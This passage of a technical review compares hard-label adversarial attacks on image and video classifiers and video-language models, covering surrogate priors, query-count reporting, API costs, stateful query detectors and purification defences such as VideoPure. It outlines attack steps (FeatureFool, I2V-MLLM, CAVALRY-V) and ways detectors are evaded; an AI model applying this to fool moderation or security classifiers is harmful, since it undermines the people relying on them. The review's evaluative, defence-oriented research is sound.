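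If the surrogate is useless, its slope is close to zero and it hardly affects the estimate. With equal numbers of directions, the formula favours Prior-OPT over Sign-OPT when α is above about √(2/(πd)). This threshold is the average cosine of a random direction, about 0.002 for a 224-by-224 image.

### Well-matched and poorly matched surrogates

Ma and colleagues tested their attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images per target model. The table gives mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. ResNet-101 and ResNet-50 are closely related convolutional networks. ViT is a vision transformer, and ConViT is a transformer with some features of a convolutional network.

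| Target | Surrogates | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | none (Sign-OPT) | 37.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| ViT | none (Sign-OPT) | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 and ConViT | 26.5 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

When the surrogate is related to the target model, Prior-OPT gets closer to the original input in 5,000 queries than Sign-OPT does in 10,000. When ResNet-50 is the only surrogate for ViT, Prior-OPT is slightly ahead of Sign-OPT at 2,000 queries but behind from 5,000 onwards, although according to the formula, almost any surrogate should help.

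The formula leaves out several things that could explain this. It doesn't count the queries used to measure the extra slopes, and errors in those measurements can give a poor prior too much weight. The number of random directions per round also matters. In Ma and colleagues' test on Swin Transformer, using fewer helped early on but hurt later. A surrogate may also stop helping after the search has moved along its direction for many rounds, because most of the remaining improvement probably lies in directions the surrogate doesn't capture.

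A poorly matched surrogate isn't always harmful. Against Swin Transformer, one surrogate reduced the distance after 10,000 queries only from 9.9 to 9.6, but five reduced it to 2.6. Four of the five were transformers or hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks. Several different surrogates are therefore safer than one when the attacker doesn't know the target's design. Xu and colleagues later combined priors from surrogates with the momentum in ARS-OPT.

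Surrogates can also supply the starting direction. Ma and colleagues tried this with PGD, a standard white-box attack that takes repeated small steps along a model's gradient. Starting from a PGD attack on ResNet-50 reduced the distance on ViT from 42.8 to 29.1 after 1,000 queries, but only from 5.2 to 5.0 after 10,000. On Inception-v4, a similar start reduced the distance from 18.1 to 12.2 after 2,000 queries, but left it slightly larger after 10,000 (4.5 instead of 4.0). V-DSA's transfer video may likewise help most when the attacker has few queries.

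### Why targeted attacks gain less

A targeted attack needs the surrogate to place the chosen class in the same region as the target model does. This is a stronger requirement than for an untargeted attack, which only needs both models to stop assigning the image its original class. The search starts in the direction of an image of the chosen class. As the direction changes, the line from the clean image may still reach that class on the target model but miss it on the surrogate. The surrogate then has no boundary for that class along the line, and so no useful gradient.

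Ma and colleagues get around this with a substitute class. They move along the same line to just beyond the distance at which the target model gives the wanted label, and use whatever wrong class the surrogate predicts there. If the surrogate still predicts the true class, they look for the first wrong class elsewhere on the line. The resulting gradient may therefore point towards a class that the attacker doesn't want.

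The results are mixed. In targeted attacks on ViT with 20,000 queries, Sign-OPT reached a mean distance of 8.3 without a surrogate. Prior-OPT did worse, reaching 11.1 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 12.7 with both ResNet-50 and ConViT, even though adding ConViT had greatly improved the untargeted attack. Prior-Sign-OPT, which relies less on the surrogates, reached 7.5 with both.

The surrogates helped more on Inception-v4, where both came from related families of convolutional networks. At 8,000 queries, the mean distance was 32.1 for Sign-OPT, 23.0 for Prior-OPT and 19.3 for Prior-Sign-OPT.

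Using an image model as a surrogate for a video model adds another difficulty because the two usually have different labels. An object classifier, for example, may have no output for an action such as playing billiards. The attacker could instead try to make each frame's internal features resemble those of a billiards clip, but the video model might not map those features to the billiards label.

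### FeatureFool: no queries at all

The limiting case is an attacker who relies entirely on the local model. *FeatureFool* does this for video classifiers, and doesn't even optimise the change for the clip under attack. It takes its pattern from another video, which can be almost anything:

1. Use optical flow to find the frame of the other video with the most motion.
2. Run that video through a local classifier and compute how each pixel in the chosen frame affects the predicted class. A method called guided backpropagation keeps only the positive effects, which gives a sharp map of the shapes the model responds to.
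3. Scale the map down and add it to every frame of the clip under attack.

The map has no negative values, so the attack can only brighten pixels. The published image-quality scores imply a typical change of about 8 to 10 steps out of 255.

The team tested the attack on C3D and I3D with 100 correctly classified clips from each of UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400. All the attacks were untargeted.

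| Local model and victim | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Same architecture, same dataset | 70–74% |
| Different architecture, same dataset | 64–68% |
| Same architecture, different dataset | 64–70% |

The top row gives the headline results, but an attacker with no information about the target can't count on having a local model that matches it so closely. The other two rows are more realistic, but each changes only one thing, and an attacker would often have to guess both the architecture and the training data.

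The fooling rates are similar to the 70% to 76% the team measured for the score-based attack BSCA, which used about 3,000 to 5,100 queries. However, a random patch attack with a single query fooled the models on 52% to 62% of clips. Its changes were far more visible, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that these classifiers are easy to disturb. The choice of frame does matter. On UCF-101, taking the map from a random frame instead of the one with the most motion reduced the fooling rate from 70% to 53% for C3D and from 74% to 57% for I3D.

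Random noise with the same size and smoothness as FeatureFool's maps would be a useful control, since DPAttack's starting noise works well on images without a local model. If the noise fooled the video classifiers nearly as often as the maps, the local model would add little.

### What a few queries would add

Without queries, the attacker doesn't learn whether the attack worked and can't choose which wrong label the model gives. In the team's examples, different source videos led to different wrong classes, but the attacker doesn't know in advance which one a given video will produce. The attacker also has to use the same strength of change for every clip, so some clips change more than necessary and others not enough.

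A few queries could fix much of this. The attacker can check the result with one query and, if it failed, try a map from another video. If each map had an independent 70% chance of working, two attempts would fool the classifier on 91% of clips and three on 97%. The true gain is probably smaller, because when one map fails on a clip, others are likely to fail too. After a success, a binary search with seven more queries can reduce the strength to within 1% of a point where the label changes.

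This would turn FeatureFool into a hard-label attack with a budget of about ten queries, though it would still be untargeted. It would also be a simple test of how much V-DSA's evolutionary stage adds, since both attacks start with a change computed on a local model.

### The costs that query counts leave out

Local computation is probably the smallest of these drawbacks. Suppose an attack takes 40 rounds and uses five surrogates, and each round requires 15 boundary tests and one gradient computation per surrogate. That is 3,200 runs of a local network, which is little work for a modern graphics processor even if each run processes a whole clip. FeatureFool needs only one gradient for each source video.

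A suitable surrogate can be much harder to find when the target's training data is private. The surrogates in both studies were trained on public datasets, usually the same ones as their targets, and anyone can download comparable models. An attacker has no such match for a classifier that a company trained on private security footage with its own set of labels. A public model may still provide a starting point for an untargeted attack, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

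The attacker could train a surrogate on clips labelled by the target, but each label takes a query. Labelling as many clips as UCF-101 contains would take 13,320 queries. If the surrogate then saved 5,000 queries per attacked clip, roughly what ResNet-50 saved against ResNet-101, the savings would exceed the labelling queries after three clips. For a single clip, attacking the target without a surrogate would take fewer queries.

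## How far do published query counts carry over to other models and settings?

For C3D on UCF-101 alone, published query counts range from 22 to more than 300,000 per clip. Much of that range comes from differences in what each attack had to achieve and how researchers counted queries, so applying one study's count to another can be misleading.

The table sets the main results side by side. Every video row uses UCF-101, and perturbations are in steps out of 255.

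| Attack and goal | Target and input | Feedback | Size of change | Queries and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack, untargeted | ResNet-50, one image | label | median L2 distance of 0.84 (pixels from 0 to 1) | 20,000, the whole budget |
| DevoPatch, targeted | ResNet-152, one image | label | patch over 23.8% of the image | mean of 1,262 up to the last improvement; budget 50,000 |
| STDE, targeted | C3D, 16 frames | label | patches over 18.7% of the video | mean of 2,700, probably up to the last improvement; budget 50,000 |
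| BSCA, untargeted | C3D, 16 frames | label | comments over 6.3% of the video | mean of 4,821, failures included; budget 10,000 |
| BSCA, untargeted | C3D, 16 frames | score | comments over 6.9% of the video | mean of 4,222, failures included; budget 10,000 |
| Sign-OPT, targeted | C3D, 16 frames | label | stops at a mean absolute perturbation of 9 | mean of 31,640; limit of 1,000 rounds |
| Wei and colleagues' attack, targeted | C3D, 16 frames | label, plus a probability to rank frames | mean absolute perturbation of 10.9 | median of 167,217 when the search stopped |
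| V-BAD, targeted | I3D, 32 frames | score | no value changes by more than 5% of its range | mean of 60,687, successes only |

The two BSCA rows can be compared directly because they come from one study and differ only in the feedback. DevoPatch and STDE are less directly comparable. Both use an evolutionary search, the same query budget, and patches cut from a target image or clip, and the query count roughly doubled from one image to 16 frames. But both searches probably stopped improving well before the budget ran out, so their counts partly reflect when that happened.

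Wei and colleagues' attack used 167,217 queries, 62 times STDE's 2,700, for the same goal on the same type of network. This doesn't make STDE 62 times more efficient, because the two attacks change the video in different ways. STDE pastes visible pieces of a billiards clip over the surfing clip, while Wei and colleagues' attack searches for a faint change spread over most of each altered frame.

Mean absolute perturbation does not show this difference. For untargeted STDE clips, Jiang, Chen and colleagues report a mean squared change of 120.2 with patches covering 4.06% of the video, which implies a typical change of about 54 steps inside the patches. At that strength, STDE's targeted patches would change the whole clip by at most about 10 steps on average, slightly less than the 10.9 for the attack that looks fainter. Extra queries can't turn one result into the other, because STDE only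 copies whole pixels and can't make a faint change.

### What does an average count?

Suppose an attack succeeds on four clips after 200, 400, 600 and 3,000 queries and never succeeds on a fifth. The same five attacks can be reported in several ways:

| Statistic | Budget of 10,000 | Budget of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all clips | 2,840 | 10,840 |
| Mean over successes | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| Median over successes | 500 | 500 |
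| Share fooled within 1,000 queries | 60% | 60% |

The mean over all clips almost quadruples when the query budget rises, even though the attack is the same. The median over successes leaves out the clip that was too hard to alter. A defender can find how many clips an attacker with 1,000 queries could alter only in the last row.

An attack that starts from a misclassified clip has no first success at which to stop counting queries, so its query count also depends on which later point is chosen. If its patches shrink to 20% of the video after 2,000 queries and to 19% after 9,000, then stay at 19% until the budget of 50,000 runs out, a paper could reasonably report 2,000, 9,000 or 50,000 queries.

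One query statistic can't always be converted into another. Patch-RS, one of the baselines in the STDE study, fooled C3D on 26.7% of UCF-101 clips in untargeted attacks. If every failed attack had used the full 10,000 queries, the failures alone would have added 7,330 to the mean, but the reported mean is 6,567. Some failed attacks must have stopped early or been counted differently, so we can't work out how many queries the successful ones took.

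### The same attack in different studies

Reruns of an attack by other researchers are a better test of whether its query counts carry over. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Hewlett Packard Labs, June 2025) compares a new attack with several older ones on four convolutional networks, C3D, TSM, TSN and SlowFast.

The new attack trains two agents, small networks that learn from rewards. One picks frames and the other picks a region within each frame, first coarsely and then more finely. The attack adds noise, blur or dead pixels of a fixed strength to those regions, and repeats until the label changes. It then removes distortions one by one as long as the clip stays misclassified.

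Only the removal step could run on labels alone. Both agents learn partly from the change in the model's confidence, so this is a score-based attack. Its low query counts are therefore weak evidence of how many queries a hard-label attack would need.

Those counts also vary widely within the study, with means from 203 to 8,710 queries across four models, two datasets and three distortions. The budget was 10,000 queries, and success rates ranged from 78% to 100%. On C3D with HMDB-51, changing only the distortion from noise to blur raised the mean from 320 queries to 8,710, a factor of 27.

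The older attacks vary even more from one study to the next. These are mean query counts for untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, from the tests that Haghjooei and Rezghi ran for TenAd and from the Hewlett Packard study:

| Attack | TenAd study | Hewlett Packard study |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' attack | 53,596 | 14,160 (30% success) |
| V-BAD | 71,481 | 4,890 (75%) |
| SVA | 4,474 | 9,507 (42%) |

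The order of the attacks by query count also differs between the two studies. SVA needed about a sixteenth as many queries as V-BAD in one and almost twice as many in the other. Wei and colleagues' attack also has two earlier figures for the same model and dataset, a median of 12,940 queries in the original paper and a mean of 49,649 that Wang and colleagues measured in 2021.

Different stopping rules, perturbation limits and trained networks could all contribute, but some of the numbers also look doubtful. In the Hewlett Packard study, the mean query count for Wei and colleagues' attack exceeds the stated limit of 10,000 in six of eight tests, which is impossible if the limit applied to that attack. On HMDB-51, the perturbations reported for the new attack are identical to three decimal places for TSM and C3D across all three distortions, which suggests a copying error.

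When the same team runs two attacks, the ratio of their query counts is usually safer to reuse than either count. However, the V-BAD and SVA results show that the attack needing fewer queries in one setting can need more in another.

### Small samples and old networks

The main hard-label video studies tested attacks on C3D, LRCN, non-local networks and TPN, usually with one clip per category. That gives only 101 clips for UCF-101, so a fooling rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

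Few of these results go beyond 16 frames. STDE's test on the non-local network with Kinetics-400 used 32 frames, and targeted attacks averaged 3,751 queries, 33% more than on UCF-101 with 16 frames, but the dataset changed as well. The same change of dataset raised the count by 29% for TPN, which received 16 frames both times, and tripled it for C3D. The extra frames may therefore have added very few queries, although the comparison is too rough to be sure.

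Newer networks differ in design and input size. *Video-Based Sexual Harassment Detection Using Fine-Tuned Video Transformers* (2026) lists the standard settings of three video transformers, which relate distant parts of a clip through attention instead of sliding filters. TimeSformer takes 8 frames, VideoMAE 16 and ViViT 32, all at 224 by 224 pixels, so their inputs have two, four and eight times as many values as the running example.

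Such an increase could matter a great deal for an attack that estimates gradients over every value. STDE would still search 40, 80 or 160 numbers, depending only on the number of frames. Choosing each rectangle takes about 25 bits in a 112-by-112 frame, and the higher resolution would add about four.

Whether transformers are harder to fool is a separate question. Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), in *VCR-Bench*, tested 19 video models on 100 Kinetics-400 clips with targeted attacks, most of which use the model's gradients. Average success rates were:

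- 49.5% for TAdaFormer, the most resistant model
- 59.6% for TPN
- 62.0% for Video Swin, a transformer
- 66.1% for TimeSformer
- 69.1% for VideoMAE
- 76.9% for R(2+1)D, a convolutional network and the least resistant model

The two designs show no clear difference, and Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that how a model combines evidence across frames matters more. The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of model. Without defences, the success rate averaged over all models ranged from 9.6% for one attack to 93.0% for others. A model's rank under these attacks may therefore not predict how it would fare against an attack that uses labels to search for patches.

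VCR-Bench supports 14 attacks. Some of them query the model for scores, but none searches using only its labels. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published hard-label search against a video transformer, though a recent preprint could easily have been missed.

Ma and colleagues ran Sign-OPT on image models without a surrogate. With 1,000 queries, the transformer ViT was harder to attack than ResNet-101, but with 10,000 it was no harder. Video transformers may show the same pattern, though they could behave differently because they also compare frames.

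The nearest recent hard-label experiment on video, in *VideoMarkBench* (2025), targets watermark detectors rather than recognition models. These detectors report only whether a video contains a hidden watermark. The experiment adapts Triangle Attack, a label-only image attack, by laying out all the frames as one large image. This approach would also work on an action classifier, but it doesn't use the similarity between frames, which many video attacks rely on to save queries.

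### What does "label only" mean for a model that writes sentences?

A video-language model that must answer from a fixed list of categories is an ordinary hard-label classifier. If the model can answer in free text, the attacker must first decide which answers count as wrong.

If an attack changes a model's answer to "What is the man doing?" from "surfing" to "riding a wave", an exact comparison of the two answers would count it as a success, even though the model has made no mistake. The attacker needs a rule for deciding which answers are wrong, and the decision boundary depends on both that rule and the question. A clip that changes the answer to this question may not change the answer to "Where is he?"

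Free text can also reveal more than a label. If the answer changes from "a man surfing" to "a man standing on a green board", an attacker whose target is billiards can see progress. They could run a language model locally to score how close each answer comes to the one they want. This helps only if small changes to the clip alter the wording, and far from the decision boundary that may be as rare as a change of label.

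Many language models also generate words partly at random, so the same clip can get different answers. A binary search for the boundary uses each answer to decide which half of the range to search next, so a single chance answer can send it the wrong way. Repeating every query five times and taking the majority answer would help, but 10,000 queries would then cover only 2,000 different clips.

### Transfer attacks on video-language models

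Research on this kind of target is still scarce. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) tabulated 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses, only four of which specifically target video. They left out preprints that had not been peer reviewed, so the true number is higher.

The attacks from 2025 and 2026 considered here prepare the clip on a surrogate and don't use the target's answers to improve it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, used BLIP-2, a public model that handles single images and text. Their attack, I2V-MLLM, has three steps:

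1. Divide the video into short segments and take the first frame of each, so that about 30% of all frames are selected.
2. Change these frames in 50 gradient steps, moving BLIP-2's internal description of them away from the original and away from the text of the correct answer. No pixel value may change by more than 16 steps.
3. Copy each frame's change to the rest of its segment.

The second step requires the questions and correct answers in advance, which a real attacker may not have. The third step ensures that the target receives altered frames whichever ones it samples. The copying raised average success on the MSVD-QA dataset from 32.7% to 58.0%.

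That average covers four video-language models and includes only questions the models had answered correctly for the clean video. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Success ranged from 45.5% on LLaVA-NeXT-Video to 74.9% on Video-LLaMA. On a second dataset, MSRVTT-QA, the paper's abstract gives an average of 58.3%, but the four results average 60.8%.

Some of these successes would probably have happened under almost any change. When Huang and colleagues tested an older attack prepared on a different video-language model, it counted as successful on 16.3% of the questions that LLaVA-NeXT-Video had answered correctly. Yet the model's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 49.0% to 50.4%, because other answers changed from wrong to right. I2V-MLLM clearly does more, since it cut the same model's accuracy to 29.3%. But a hard-label search that treated every changed answer as a success would waste queries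 on meaningless changes.

*CAVALRY-V* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to produce the changes to a video instead of optimising each clip separately. It uses the small public model InternVL-2.5-1B as the surrogate. Training begins with 400 million captioned images, continues with questions about images, and ends with video frames. Once trained, the network can alter a video several minutes long within seconds, changing each value by at most 16 steps.

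CAVALRY-V had a modest effect on commercial models. On MMBench-Video, a set of questions about videos lasting 30 seconds to six minutes, it lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 1.88 to 1.70 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 1.59 to 1.39, losses of about 10% and 13%. The 22.8% figure in the abstract is how much more CAVALRY-V reduced scores, on average, than the best rival attack did. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the advantage over the best rival was 0.01 points. The main results include no comparison with random noise of the same strength, so they don't show how much of the loss any visible disturbance would cause.

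Higher success rates can reflect a looser definition of success. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) reports success on up to 96.5% of clips when attacking models that describe driving scenes. The paper measures how much an answer changed by how few words it shared with the original. By that measure, "The car slows down for a pedestrian" and "A vehicle brakes as someone crosses the road" differ greatly because they share only two of 13 distinct words, but a driver would react to both in the same way.

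These teams use surrogates for practical reasons. With a surrogate, the attacker can alter a video to make the correct answer less likely without first finding a decision boundary in the target's free-text answers. The attacker can then test the altered video on many questions and targets. Zhang, Hu and colleagues add that optimising step by step is impractical for videos with thousands of frames.

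Querying the target would also be slow. If a video-language model takes ten seconds to answer, 10,000 queries take about 28 hours for one clip and one question. *FeatureFool* avoids target queries too, although it attacks ordinary classifiers. None of these transfer results gives a query count that belongs in the table at the start of this section, and they can't show how many queries a hard-label search on the same models would need.

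## What can a defender do with the attacker's need for queries?

A hard-label attacker has to send the target model many clips, and the service's operator receives all of them. The operator can charge for the clips, limit how fast they arrive, look for suspicious patterns among them, return less information, or alter each clip before classifying it. Charging does little to stop an attack at current prices.

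### What do the queries cost?

Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API pricing* lists label detection in stored videos at $0.10 a minute after 1,000 free minutes each month. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists the same rate. Both services return scores as well as labels, so their prices are only a guide to what a label-only service might charge.

Sixteen frames last only 0.64 seconds at 25 frames a second, so the bill for such short clips depends heavily on rounding. Google's general rule is to round partial minutes up to the next full minute, but in its worked examples it first adds up the seconds across all of a month's requests. The table gives the cost both ways, ignoring the free minutes.

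| Queries | Similar count on C3D with UCF-101 | 0.64-second clips, seconds added up | 10-second clips, seconds added up | Every clip billed as a full minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | STDE, targeted | $2.88 | $45 | $270 |
| 18,000 | Opt-attack, untargeted | $19.20 | $300 | $1,800 |
| 200,000 | Opt-attack, targeted | $213 | $3,333 | $20,000 |

A $45 bill won't deter anyone with a serious reason to get one video past a classifier, and raising the price would burden honest customers just as much.

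Rate limits slow an attack down. By default, Google Cloud allows each project 60 requests a minute and processes about three minutes of video per minute. With 0.64-second clips, the attacker reaches the request limit first, and the three query counts take 45 minutes, 5 hours and 2.3 days. With 10-second clips, the processing limit allows only 18 clips a minute, so the same counts take 2.5 hours, 17 hours and 7.7 days. Customers can raise these limits up to a maximum, but to go beyond it they have to submit a justification for Google to review.

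Slower answers would delay some attacks more than others, because not all of them can send queries in parallel. Sign-OPT can submit all 200 test inputs for an update at once, since none depends on the answer to another. STDE as published builds each candidate from the population left by the previous round, so it has to wait for each answer before sending the next query. If each answer took ten seconds, 2,700 queries would take 7.5 hours.

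A rate limit slows an attack without stopping it, and it can also slow a legitimate customer sorting a large archive, who may send as many clips as an attacker. A ban can end an attack long before the query fees matter to the attacker, but the operator needs some way to tell the attacker from such a customer.

### Detecting near-copies

The clips in an attack are mostly versions of one another, while an archive contains many different scenes. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for images on this difference. "Stateful" means that the service remembers earlier queries instead of judging each one alone. The detector works as follows:

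1. A small neural network converts each submitted image into a list of 256 numbers. Chen, Carlini and Wagner trained it to give similar lists to images that look alike, even after a shift, rotation or change of brightness.
2. The service stores each account's recent lists. When a new image arrives, it calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar ones.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the service reports an attack and clears the account's history. It can also ban the account.

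The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 against two targeted, label-only attacks. The Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. NES, which estimates gradients from the labels of images near the current one, took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, but an attacker banned at each detection would have needed hundreds of accounts for the Boundary Attack and thousands for NES.

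Both results work out at one detection for every 51 queries, which is about as often as this detector can trigger, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and starts again after each detection. If video attacks triggered it just as reliably, 2,700 queries would lead to about 53 bans, 18,000 to about 350 and 200,000 to about 3,900. Whether the bans stop attackers depends on how easily they can get new accounts. At a dollar each, 53 accounts cost little more than the queries, but they are much harder to get if the service requires a different payment card for each one.

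*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with recent queries from all accounts. It rounds pixel values coarsely, so that small changes usually disappear, then converts pieces of the image into short codes with a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. A small set of these codes forms the image's fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares more than a threshold number of codes with an earlier one, the system flags the query. The average time for this check doesn't grow with the number of stored images.

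Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks, including HopSkipJumpAttack and the Boundary Attack. Blacklight detected most of them within two to six queries. Detecting the Boundary Attack took just under 40 queries on average, because that attack starts from an image of another class.

Blacklight also flagged more than 90% of queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack. The earlier detector flagged less than 2%, because it is designed to flag only one query in 51. The share of queries flagged matters most when an attacker has many accounts and can switch to a new one after each ban. Instead of banning accounts, the service can reject every flagged query, so the attacker learns nothing from it. With this response, Li, Shan and colleagues cut the attacks' success rate to 0%, compared with 78% to 100% under the earlier detector.

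### False alarms on video

Chen, Carlini and Wagner set their threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if someone submitted them in random order. They acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. At 0.1%, a service that receives a million honest queries a day would get 1,000 false alarms, too many for automatic bans.

The false-positive rate could be much higher for video than for CIFAR-10, which consists of unrelated photographs, because real customers may submit very similar footage. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives stills from a security camera as an example of harmless queries that similarity detectors may flag. A fixed camera that sends a clip of an empty corridor every ten seconds would produce many near-identical clips.

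Neither Chen, Carlini and Wagner nor Li, Shan and colleagues tested their detectors on video, so the published detection rates may not apply there. STDE's clips should be easy to match because two of its first candidates usually have mostly identical pixels. Each candidate usually leaves about three quarters of the video untouched and fills the rest from the same target clip. A useful test would measure how quickly a detector flags STDE and how often it flags footage from fixed cameras at the same threshold.

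Some attacks also use too few queries for this kind of detection. DPAttack often succeeded within 50 queries, before a detector that needs 50 earlier queries could have flagged it. Blacklight might still have caught it, but neither detector can catch an attack such as *FeatureFool*, which makes no queries. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), adaptive attackers have also weakened detectors that compare individual queries.

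Another method, which *Enhancing Stateful Detection* calls boundary detection, flags accounts that submit many inputs for which the model's two highest class probabilities are nearly equal, whether or not the inputs are similar. The operator can see these probabilities even if customers can't. The method is suited to detecting hard-label attacks because they use most of their queries near the decision boundary, and it shouldn't flag the empty corridor if the model classifies it confidently. However, an inaccurate model, such as C3D on Kinetics-400, may also give nearly equal probabilities for many honest clips, so false alarms could be a problem here too.

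### Is it worth hiding the scores?

Honest customers use scores to decide which labels to trust. In its *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, AWS advises customers whose applications are sensitive to false positives to discard labels below a confidence threshold. Customers of its image service can also send uncertain results to human reviewers. Without scores, customers would have to accept every label, review all of them or check a random sample.

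Hiding the scores gives limited protection. In the BSCA comparison by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, hiding them usually lowered the fooling rate by 9 to 17 percentage points and raised the average query count by at most about 2,600. At the prices above, 2,600 more queries with 10-second clips would cost the attacker $43. STDE doesn't use scores, so hiding them has no effect on it.

A service could keep some of the benefit for customers by applying the threshold itself and returning "unsure" for clips that need review. But that answer would also give an attacker a very coarse score. If an altered surfing clip changes from "surfing" to "unsure", the attacker learns that the alterations are helping, even though the clip hasn't yet received a wrong label.

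Hiding the scores is an easy precaution for a service whose customers never look at them, but it could do more harm than good for a moderation service that sends doubtful clips to people. A human reviewer might notice a billiard table pasted over a surfer, but would see fewer of the doubtful clips if the service could no longer identify them.

### Image defences against STDE

The operator can also try to remove an attacker's changes before classifying the clip. Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested STDE against two such defences, both designed for images, by applying each one to every frame separately. Local Gradient Smoothing suppresses areas with unusually high activation, on the assumption that a patch is likely to be there. Digital Watermarking treats the patch as a visible watermark to be erased.

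STDE still fooled the models on 98% to 100% of the UCF-101 clips. The table gives the share of the video that the patches covered.

| Target model and goal | No defence | Local Gradient Smoothing | Digital Watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, untargeted | 4.06% | 2.96% | 4.00% |
| Non-local, untargeted | 0.70% | 0.62% | 0.63% |
| TPN, untargeted | 3.64% | 2.64% | 3.33% |
| C3D, targeted | 18.70% | 19.00% | 18.96% |
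| Non-local, targeted | 9.33% | 9.02% | 12.45% |
| TPN, targeted | 9.41% | 8.59% | 10.15% |

In all six untargeted tests, the defence helped the attacker, who could succeed with smaller patches. Jiang, Chen and colleagues explain that both defences damage the clean video, which leaves the model closer to a mistake before the attack begins. They don't report the models' accuracy on clean clips with the defences on, so we can't tell how much damage there was.

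The best result for a defence was in the targeted attack on the non-local network, where Digital Watermarking forced the patches to cover a third more of the video. The average number of queries changed little in any test, staying between about 2,350 and 2,850.

The high fooling rates are less surprising because STDE starts with clips that already fool the model. If the attacker queries the defended model, each label reflects the defence's effect, so the search keeps only patches that work despite it, whether or not the attacker knows the defence is there.

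Both defences also ignore changes between frames. STDE often puts a patch in one frame and leaves its neighbours clean, so a piece of billiard table may appear for only a fraction of a second. A defence could look for this by comparing neighbouring frames. For example, replacing each pixel with its median value over three consecutive frames would remove a patch that appears in only one of them, provided the background barely moves. This would also blur fast movement, and an attacker could respond by patching consecutive frames, so the main gain might be that the patches become larger and easier to see. The STDE paper doesn't test a defence like this.

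### Removing faint changes with a diffusion model

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VideoPure*, took up the defence of video models two years after STDE. Their method, published in January 2025, uses a video diffusion model to remove faint changes. It adds noise to the clip until the attacker's pattern is partly buried, then removes the noise step by step. The diffusion model learned from ordinary videos, so what it restores should look like an ordinary video. Noise can also bury useful detail, and VideoPure includes three steps to limit the damage:

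1. **Adding noise.** It uses noise predicted by the diffusion model instead of random noise, and copies the first frame's prediction to every frame. This preserves more of the video's structure while still losing the fine detail in which the attacker's changes are hidden.
2. **Removing noise.** At each step, it makes an estimate of the clean video and pushes it away from the submitted clip, to remove more of the attacker's changes. It also uses optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent.
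3. **Voting.** The classifier labels all seven estimates produced along the way, and the most common label wins.

The main tests used 32-frame clips of 224 by 224 pixels and allowed the attacker to change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255. The table gives the accuracy of a non-local network on 101 UCF-101 clips. Accuracy starts at 100% because the team chose only clips that the undefended models classified correctly. EOT is a white-box attack like PGD, but it averages over repeated runs to deal with random defences.

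| Defence | Clean clips | PGD, unaware of the defence | PGD, aware of it | EOT, aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.9% | not applicable | not applicable |
| JPEG compression | 99% | 8.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Temporal shuffling | 95% | 84.1% | 12.9% | 5.9% |
| DiffPure | 94% | 88.2% | 72.3% | 39.6% |
| VideoPure | 96% | 94.1% | 100% | 97.0% |

Temporal shuffling puts the frames in a random order before classifying the clip. It works well but fails if the attacker expects it. DiffPure, an earlier diffusion defence for images, adds random noise instead of predicted noise. Here it used the same video diffusion model as VideoPure.

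VideoPure has the best results in the table, and its accuracy on clean clips was between 91% and 98% across both datasets and both models. But its 100% accuracy against an informed attacker is too high to be credible. An attacker who knows about a defence can always ignore that knowledge, so the best informed attack must do at least as well as an uninformed one. When Jiang, Chen and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 steps, the uninformed attack reduced accuracy to 73.3% while the informed attack left it at 100%, so the informed attack evidently missed changes that work.

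The likely reason is that VideoPure's many steps and its vote make gradients hard to estimate, so the attacker has trouble telling which changes would help. AutoAttack, a stronger set of white-box attacks, lowered VideoPure's accuracy to 73.3% on 30 UCF-101 clips, DiffPure's to 26.7%, and temporal shuffling's to 3.3%.

Hard-label attacks don't need the model's gradients, so they would be a good test of this explanation. None of the attacks in the study used the defended model's labels to guide their search. The closest were transfer attacks prepared on another video model, with changes of up to 16 steps. Average accuracy under these attacks was 50.8% with VideoPure and 32.3% with no defence.

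VideoPure also has no random step, so the same clip should always get the same label, which suits a binary search. An attack such as Sign-OPT would be the natural choice for testing faint changes. STDE would instead test whether VideoPure removes a realistic piece of billiard table, which its diffusion model might leave in place because it learned from ordinary videos.

VideoPure is also slow. It took 8.5 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, apparently for each video, compared with 37.8 seconds for the more accurate version of DiffPure. At that speed, an attack of 2,700 queries takes 6.4 hours on one card, and one of 200,000 takes almost 20 days. But the operator has to run the defence on every legitimate clip too, so a service that receives a million clips a day would need about 98 of these cards running continuously.

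### Random answers and adversarial training

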